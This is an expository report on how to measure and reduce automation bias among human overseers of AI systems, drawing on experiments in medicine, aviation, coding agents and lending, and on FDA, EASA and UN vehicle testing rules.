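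Another reanalysis was of a hotel review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering their opinions as well as the AI's. If a bank found the same, training its officers to rely on the system either more or less would hardly help. They would need information that the system doesn't have, such as what an applicant's employer tells them by phone.

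The method can also weight mistakes differently, so a discriminatory refusal could count for more than a bad loan. But its benchmark is hard to estimate. The figure of 196 relies on hindsight, because it assumes the ideal decision-maker could tell from each file whether the human or the AI was right. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and ask whether the human or the AI does better in each group. Their example uses 4,000 decisions by 200 people, far more data than A's 200 files provide. The method also covers only choices between two answers, so it would not suit an officer who can approve a smaller loan than the applicant asked for.

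### What each calculation requires

| Measure | Result for A | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 15% | A log of overrides |
| Catch rate and false override rate | 60% and 10% | Known right answers |
| Sensitivity and criterion | 1.53 and 0.51 | Known right answers, with both right and wrong recommendations |
| Automation bias | 20 percentage points | Known right answers and an unaided condition |
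| Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance | 0.75 and 0.60 | Known right answers and a first decision on every file |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | 14 and 8 decisions | Known right answers, a first decision, a cost for each kind of mistake and a way to estimate the benchmark |

Known answers are the hardest requirement to meet outside a prepared test, because the ground truth is often missing or disputed.

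A test can't include an unaided condition if people can't do the task without the system. For example, nobody can search a million card payments for fraud by hand. The tester can still calculate a catch rate for the payments the system flags, but can't tell how much of the over-reliance is automation bias because there is no unaided performance to compare with.

An officer can make a first decision only if they can see the file before the recommendation. Many screens show the score with the file. The bank could hide the score during a test, but this may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate than those who saw its prediction immediately,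 but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. An officer who does well in a two-step test may therefore rely on the system differently at a branch where the score appears as soon as the file opens.

In that case, the bank can randomly assign some officers to keep the normal screen and others to work without the score. The difference in accuracy between the two groups on files where the system is wrong measures automation bias under near-normal conditions, but only as a group average.

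## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Researchers have run comparisons of this kind since the 1990s. They decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, randomly assign who receives them, and compare the groups' decisions. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference almost certainly comes from the advice, since nothing else systematically separates them. An auditor can use these experiments to measure how strongly wrong advice misleads people who do regulated work, and to test measures that a provider might offer as proof of compliance, such as an on-screen warning.

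### From the cockpit to the clinic

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of students in a simulated flight task. Some had a highly reliable computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them to act, while others monitored the instruments themselves. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. Students also followed the computer's wrong instructions, even when their training and the instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

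Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research in 2012, focusing on healthcare. They found 74 relevant studies and pooled the few they could combine. Wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with an uncertainty range from 11% to 44%. Clinicians who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases on their own would make about 25 with wrong advice.

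The same ratio in the cockpit experiment is about 14. The students could easily read the instruments, so they hardly ever missed an event without the computer, and almost every miss with it was due to automation bias. Clinical cases are hard enough that doctors get many of them wrong even without bad advice. A risk ratio therefore depends as much on how hard the task is as on how far people defer to a machine.

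### Radiologists at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

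In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries of the brain. They judged each scan twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers still called those scans unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans called unremarkable: no AI | Scans called unremarkable: AI false alarm |
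|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. In the aneurysm study, the false alarms made no difference to very experienced readers, but the study included only three such readers.

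The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI, so the gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. For example, if those readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

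These radiologists mostly made errors of commission. A newer mammography study tested cases where the AI overlooks a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at the images, which fits the theory that automation bias is largely a matter of attention.

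Some people judge a case correctly but still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of cancer risk. When they categorised a case correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the right plan after a wrong categorisation in only 4.3% of evaluations. A loan officer could similarly write "income sufficient" in the file and then confirm the AI's refusal. A bank that tested only how officers assess applicants would miss this error, so the test has to score the final decision.

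### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

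Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six patients, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the three faulty ones lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the optional advice.

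Physicians in the trial had certificates for 20 hours of relevant training, far more than most loan officers are likely to get, yet they still over-relied substantially on the AI a short time later. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### Checking the work of AI agents

Overseers increasingly review finished work from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers called this last kind of failure a silent defect. They had told participants that the check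 covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Programming skill helped, with catch rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds in lending, a bank should choose overseers more for their skill at assessing loans than for their experience with AI.

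Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed another rated their checking almost a full point more thorough for the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who gave higher ratings overall did not check more than others. A bank could ask an officer which files they had checked most carefully, but it could not use the ratings to rank its officers.

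### Bankers and recruiters

The experiment closest to the loan officer's job comes from the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier decided how much of a loan to repay or done timed arithmetic, so a good choice earned the professional more money.

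The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups: 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither AI much. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They were also just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, despite the warning. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, and no automation bias.

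Yet the discriminatory AI changed who got the loans and jobs. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. The professionals exercised plenty of independent judgement, but this did not protect the applicants, because a weak influence that always points the same way adds up over many decisions. An auditor who checked only how often the professionals agreed with the AI would have missed this effect.

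The result also depends on what counts as wrong advice. The generic AI for lending predicted repayment correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair one, although the researchers did not test either on a separate set of applicants. Someone who judges advice by repayments would say that the professionals relied too little on the generic AI, while someone who judges it by equal treatment would say that they relied on it too much.

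The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

### Evidence against a general bias

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also tested for automation bias and did not find it. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, they gave people a prediction along with information that cast doubt on it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants, including 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

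Comparing how people respond to AI and human advice is a narrower test than the one Article 14 calls for. Someone who defers to any confident adviser would show no automation bias in this comparison but would still accept a lot of wrong AI output. A bank whose officers do this has much the same problem whether or not they would defer equally to a human colleague.

In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whatever its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show it. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that it had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but other differences between the two samples could also explain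 the result.

An average catch rate can hide selective adherence. An officer might catch most wrongful refusals when the applicant has a familiar name but miss most when the name is foreign. The bank could detect this by giving all its officers the same file, with a familiar name for half of them and a foreign name for the other half.

Specialists sometimes rely on AI too little. In a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists judging skin images, their own speciality, relied mostly on themselves rather than the AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, contrasts that result with its own, in which a group of mostly nurses judged short descriptions of patients in primary care. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the right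 ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes research in which people who overestimated their own skill also relied too little on AI advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists in real clinics uncritically copied a chatbot's assessments. The chatbot interviewed patients and prepared a report for the specialist. If specialists had simply adopted its assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of colleagues without the chatbot, but a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This suggests that the specialists were not copying uncritically, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch errors, since the researchers did not plant any.

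How far people follow wrong advice depends on their skill, the difficulty of the case and how the screen presents the advice, and the experiments don't support the idea that people nearly always defer to machines. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts and distrusted sound advice. A provider therefore has to find out how its own overseers behave rather than assume they will act like Dratsch's radiologists or Gaudeul's bankers.

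### Warnings and instructions

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested it on a made-up medical task. Participants looked at tissue samples with dark and light cells and judged whether each patient was ill by which colour was more common. An AI gave them suggestions that were systematically wrong for one type of sample.

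In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped.

The third experiment included people who worked without AI, and their results show how limited the benefit of a warning can be. On the samples where the AI was wrong, participants with AI advice made mistakes 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one. People working without AI made mistakes 4% of the time. The wrong advice therefore added about 31 percentage points of error, and the warning removed 3 of them. A provider could truthfully report that its warning reduced over-reliance even though about nine-tenths of the added error remained.

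Participants in these experiments also tended to repeat the AI's mistakes after it had stopped helping them. This makes automation bias harder to measure, because testers need to know how people decide without advice. An officer who has worked with the scoring system for two years may have learned to make the same errors. The officer's unaided decisions would then look much like the system's, and the test would show little automation bias. New officers, or officers from a bank that uses a different system, would give a better comparison.

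*Check the box!* (2023), by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues, tested how instructions affect people who use an AI-based dashboard to choose job applicants. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked more of the underlying information, and those who checked more chose more suitable applicants. This suggests that a warning can change what people look at, but it is weaker evidence that the warning improved their choices.

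More thorough instruction has had mixed effects. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission. That makes sense if omissions come from inattention. A trained officer may look twice at a surprising refusal, but nothing on the screen prompts the officer to look for a mistake the system has failed to flag.

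### Practice with failures

Spain's guide recommends exposing overseers to forced errors, and some evidence supports this. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards than those who were only told that it could fail. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the researchers concluded that the training reduces the risk but does not remove it.

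The benefit may not last, so a bank that runs a forced error session in January can't assume that it still has an effect in June. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the exact figures mean little, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure in the round and 40% afterwards.

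Telling people about their own mistakes looks more promising. Between the two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The catch rate for silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this rise, since no group did both rounds without the feedback. Still, a forced error session is probably more useful if officers see exactly which files they got wrong than if the bank only keeps the scores.

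Exposure to failures can also make people trust an AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it performed as well as anyone could have expected. After the training, the bank should therefore count how often overseers reject correct advice as well as how often they catch wrong advice.

### Accountability and effort

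In another flight simulation, participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, according to *Check the box!*. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. That should worry anyone who relies on a second officer to review refusals, especially if that officer sees the first one's decision.

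But when Kupfer and colleagues merely told participants that they were responsible for the hiring decision, they did not check more. The difference may be that people can ignore a statement of responsibility without consequences. A bank does roughly the same as the hiring experiment when it writes "the officer bears responsibility for the decision" into a job description. Having officers explain three randomly chosen approvals to a manager each week would be closer to the flight simulation.

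Accountability measures can increase over-reliance on AI if they make overriding a recommendation harder than accepting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer. Many organisations ask overseers to justify an override in writing but let them accept a recommendation with one click. The written justification gives auditors a useful record but probably increases over-reliance. Asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance, but it would also add work.

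### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice is one of several "cognitive forcing" measures, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these measures on 199 people. The measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation, but participants least liked the ones that worked best. The measures helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't.

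Deciding first has good support, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The drawback is that people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it against a better one. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, where everyone answered first, participants rejected most of the AI's correct advice when it contradicted them. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so these rejections can't all be attributed to answering first. A regulator that rewarded banks for asking officers to decide first should also check how often the officers then reject sound recommendations.

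An officer in a hurry can also enter "approve" for every file, look at the recommendation and then decide. The bank would have a first decision for every file, but those decisions would not show the officer's own judgment. It could spot this by checking how long officers spent on each file before entering the first decision.

### Explanations and second opinions

Explaining an AI's output to help people judge it has had disappointing results, though Article 14 refers to interpretation tools. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Decisions were no more accurate than when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant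 effect on how well people and AI performed together. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easy compared with solving the whole task. For example, the officer can check "Refused because of an unpaid debt of €4,000 to an energy supplier" by looking for proof of payment, but "Refused because of payment history (weight 0.42)" gives the officer nothing to check.

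Even a display that helps people check an AI's work can give them false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen for reviewing the work of an AI agent that searches the web. It listed the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent had rated as met, and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company used both this screen and the standard one, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

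With the new screen, the twelve participants judged 77% of the answers correctly, compared with 73% before, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. They found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The green ticks may have contributed, because the screen also showed them for requirements the agent had wrongly assessed as met.

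The best result for language model advice in 2026 came from showing physicians accuracy ratings alongside the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier trial's design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these aids, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9.

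The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together, so it can't show which of them helped. If it was the traffic light, the physicians may just have followed a second AI opinion that happened to be better than the first, without becoming any more critical. That is still a gain for patients, and it should count under Article 14(2), which aims to reduce risk. But it is weak evidence that overseers remain aware of automation bias, and an overseer might be worse off than before when the light is green and the advice is wrong.

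### What a provider could prove with its own experiment

None of these remedies works reliably enough for a regulator to assume it will work at a particular bank. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, argues that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case. A software company could supply part of that proof by randomly assigning loan officers to its normal screen or to one with the remedy, and giving both groups the same files containing planted errors.

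The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose officers accept 40% of wrong recommendations on the normal screen, and the company hopes a new design will reduce this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 350 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. If each officer sees ten wrong recommendations, 35 officers per group would be enough if each officer's decisions were independent of each other. But a careless officer tends to miss several errors, and with a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one officer's decisions, the company needs about 100 officers per group. A large provider could run an experiment of this size, but a small one would need several banks to take part.

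A well-run trial of this size would show that the new screen caused the improvement for similar officers working on similar files. The choice of files matters a great deal, since participants in the coding experiment caught only 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. A provider could make almost any screen look effective by planting mostly obvious errors, so an auditor should ask who chose the errors and whether they resemble the ones the system makes in use.

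The trial could not show how the officers would behave after months of routine work. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes, and on average half the recommendations they saw contained an error. Participants who reviewed the web agent's answers said they would check less carefully in everyday life. In an experiment, no real customer is wrongly refused, no branch manager is waiting for the file, and taking part is a break from the usual work. Errors are also rarer at a branch, which makes them harder to notice. The new screen might still help under those conditions, or the officers might stop looking at it by the second month.

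## Simulated-use tests that product regulators already require

Makers of medical devices and aircraft already test how people use their products before a regulator approves them for sale, and many carmakers have to show how their driver assistance systems keep drivers attentive. A software company could use many of the same methods to test loan officers, but it would have to adapt them because these regulators mostly ask whether a product leads people into mistakes, while Article 14 also concerns whether people catch the product's mistakes.

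### The FDA's process for medical devices

The most detailed procedure is in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the United States. Manufacturers can depart from its recommendations if they satisfy the law in another way. The FDA revised the document in August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors firm, reports that the revision has new definitions and shorter advice on paperwork but keeps the central framework. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also finds no fundamental change in what the FDA expects of the final test.

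A manufacturer first describes who will use the device, where, and through what interface. For software that marks suspected tumours on mammograms, the users might be breast specialists and general radiologists who work in a dim room with frequent interruptions.

The manufacturer then lists the users' tasks and identifies the critical ones, those that could cause serious harm if someone did them wrongly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care, so examining the parts of an image that the software left unmarked could be a critical task. The FDA gives more weight to the severity of the harm than to the likelihood of the error, because nobody can reliably estimate that likelihood before watching people use the device.

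The manufacturer then tests early prototypes to find errors and tries to change the design to prevent them. The FDA prefers design changes to protective features such as alerts and warning screens. It ranks written warnings and training last, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual nearby. A training slide about automation bias would therefore be in the weakest category.

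The final step is a validation test of the finished design. Participants have to resemble the real users and normally can't be the manufacturer's employees. The 2016 text sets a general minimum of 15 people for each distinct group of users, so the mammography software would need 15 breast specialists and 15 general radiologists if the two groups are likely to use it differently. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour in some cases and a day or more in others, so that the training isn't still fresh in their memory when they take the test.

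Participants perform every critical task under realistic conditions and without help. The tester doesn't ask them to think aloud, since people don't do that at work. Participants have the instructions if real users would, but nobody tells them to read the instructions. The tester asks open questions to check understanding that can't be observed in behaviour, such as knowing when not to use the device.

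The manufacturer has to define success for each task in advance. The tester records errors and close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it before harm occurs. The tester then interviews participants and asks how each error happened. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the on-screen options confused them, and two people who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and no errors occur.

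An interview with a loan officer could be just as useful, because the log doesn't show why the officer accepted a wrongful refusal. But the FDA acknowledges that people sometimes don't notice their errors or can't explain them, so a recording of what the officer opened would help check the officer's explanation.

### A judgement about each error instead of a pass rate

The FDA treats the validation test as mainly qualitative and rejects numerical acceptance criteria, such as a minimum score for participants. A sample of 15 participants is meant to reveal most of the problems in an interface, but it is far too small to measure a catch rate precisely.

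The decision to require a redesign depends on whether changing the product could prevent a serious error. A single participant's mistake may therefore be enough to require one, while a mistake by several participants may be acceptable. In another FDA example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They have read the warning and know the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk because changing the interface is unlikely to help and the benefits of the blood glucose meter outweigh the risk of infection.

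A manufacturer that wants to leave a serious error uncorrected has to show that reducing it further is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. It can't promise more training without data showing that the training works, or put off a feasible fix until the next version.

This fits Article 14 fairly well, since the provider's duty is to enable oversight and the FDA asks what the design contributed to each failure. But a provider could excuse automation bias, as it might the skipped wipe, by arguing that officers will always trust good software. A regulator should ask for evidence before accepting that. Asking people to decide before they see the advice has reduced over-reliance in experiments, so a provider that never tried it can hardly claim that nothing more was practical.

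### When the device itself is wrong

The FDA's procedure can reveal over-reliance only if the device gives wrong output during the test. The FDA's definition of a use error can cover over-reliance, because it includes failures to act and excludes only results caused solely by a failure of the device. If the software misses a tumour and the radiologist, who was supposed to examine the whole image, misses it too, the radiologist's miss can count as a use error because the software's failure wasn't the only cause. The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm.

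A manufacturer therefore has good reason to include some images that the software got wrong. But if its risk analysis doesn't list checking the output as a critical task, it could run the entire test with correct output. Such a test might show that radiologists can find every button and understand every symbol, but not whether they would catch a tumour the software missed.

Manufacturers can also explain away some errors as "test artifacts", meaning errors caused by the test conditions. The FDA's example is a participant who doesn't check a component's expiry date because they don't expect anything in a test to be out of date. A loan officer might similarly say they accepted a wrong score because they assumed the software company had brought a working system. That may be true, or the officer may trust the system just as much at the branch. Telling participants how often the system is wrong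 in normal use would make the excuse less plausible. The FDA warns that a manufacturer who attributes many errors to test artifacts may have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

Since August 2026, three categories have determined whether a manufacturer must submit a new validation test to the FDA. FDA staff explained them at a town hall, transcribed as *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). If a change to an existing device doesn't affect its users, uses, interface, training or labelling, the manufacturer submits only a conclusion and a short summary. If no critical task is new or affected, or the existing safeguards are adequate, it explains why it isn't submitting a new test. Otherwise it submits a full report with test results. The categories only determine what the manufacturer submits, and it still has to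 decide which tests its own development process needs.

The staff's examples for the lightest category include software that detects gastrointestinal lesions and has an improved detection algorithm but the same interface. That classification seems too lenient where automation bias is concerned. The new algorithm may miss fewer lesions overall but different ones, so a doctor who learned where to double-check the old version could now check the wrong places.

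### What the FDA advises on automation bias and limitations

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA describes commission and omission errors caused by automation bias. It adds that the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because people don't have time to consider other information.

The guidance explains which software counts as a medical device. US law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA considers such review unrealistic for urgent decisions. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from factors such as blood pressure and smoking, but it would regulate the same software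 if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used, and which groups of patients it may serve badly. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient, and present the most relevant information first to avoid overwhelming the reader. A bank's scoring system could follow the same advice by displaying "No tax return on file: score less reliable for self-employed applicants" next to its recommendation.

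The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the criterion. This is a weak safeguard, because software can be exempted from the device rules on the basis of an independent review that nobody has observed. Like the word "enabled" in Article 14, the criterion concerns what the software makes possible, which is hard to know without watching people use it. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had time to question ChatGPT's advice, and many were still misled by it.

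For AI that does count as a medical device, the FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025. Under it, manufacturers would describe all known limitations, even modest ones, such as training data with only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. They would also treat misunderstood information as a risk. If they use a usability evaluation to show they have controlled this risk, it should demonstrate that users can find the information and apply it in real clinical decisions. For complex devices, the FDA suggests a clinical study that records how users interpreted the AI's output and what they did next.

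That is close to the most demanding reading of Article 14(4)(a), which would require an overseer to act on a limitation, not just recite it. However, the evaluation is optional for devices without critical tasks, and the guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA aims to finalise the guidance in the 2027 fiscal year and to draft separate advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices before and after they go on sale.

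### Pilots and flight deck equipment

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a rule specifically about human error, CS 25.1302, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has a nearly identical one. It applies to the equipment that pilots of large aeroplanes use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can do their tasks safely. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors that can reasonably be expected from pilots acting in good faith.

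How the manufacturer proves this depends on how new and complex the equipment is. For a familiar display, a comparison with an approved design may be enough. For something new, evaluators watch pilots use it in a mock-up, a simulator or an aircraft, often in scenarios that include failures. They check whether the pilots noticed what was happening, made errors and recovered from them. As with medical devices, the rule sets no pass rate. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance, and the aviation authority decides whether the evidence is good enough.

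The results of a simulated-use test can depend heavily on the scenario, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. After two fatal crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when the aircraft's software unexpectedly pushed the nose down. The tests did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger this, so the pilots didn't face the other alarms the fault would also set off. In the accidents, crews faced several warnings at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

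A software company could make a similar omission by planting a wrong score in an otherwise quiet test session. At the branch, the same data-feed fault might produce twenty strange scores in one afternoon, while customers are calling about delays.

EASA is now extending its approach to AI. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asked applicants to give users timely and sufficiently detailed explanations, and to monitor whether the system was operating within the conditions it was designed for. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, which includes human factors and covers both AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team. The proposal is meant to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft through aviation law rather than directly. Oversight of a cockpit AI assistant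 could therefore come under a regulator with long experience of watching pilots work, while most authorities for credit and hiring systems won't have that kind of experience.

### Drivers who stop paying attention

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. The EU and many countries outside it use the regulation to approve vehicles, but the United States does not. Manufacturers must keep the driver engaged, guard against foreseeable misuse and over-reliance, and avoid exaggerating the system's abilities.

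The regulation defines engagement by the driver's behaviour, which makes it measurable. The car monitors signs such as whether the driver is looking at the road. If the driver looks away for about five seconds at normal speeds, the car must issue a warning, which becomes more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must act as though the driver were unable to drive.

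A national type-approval authority decides whether the system complies. The authority or a technical service reviews the manufacturer's documents and safety analysis, and the car undergoes tests on a track and on public roads. A test driver can look away on purpose and time the warning. This proves that the car detects inattention, but it doesn't measure how attentive ordinary customers will be after six months. Manufacturers also have to monitor the system in use and report safety problems, which partly makes up for this limitation.

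A bank's software could use a similar measure, for example by warning an officer who confirms a refusal without opening the payslips. But an officer can open a payslip without reading it, just as a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

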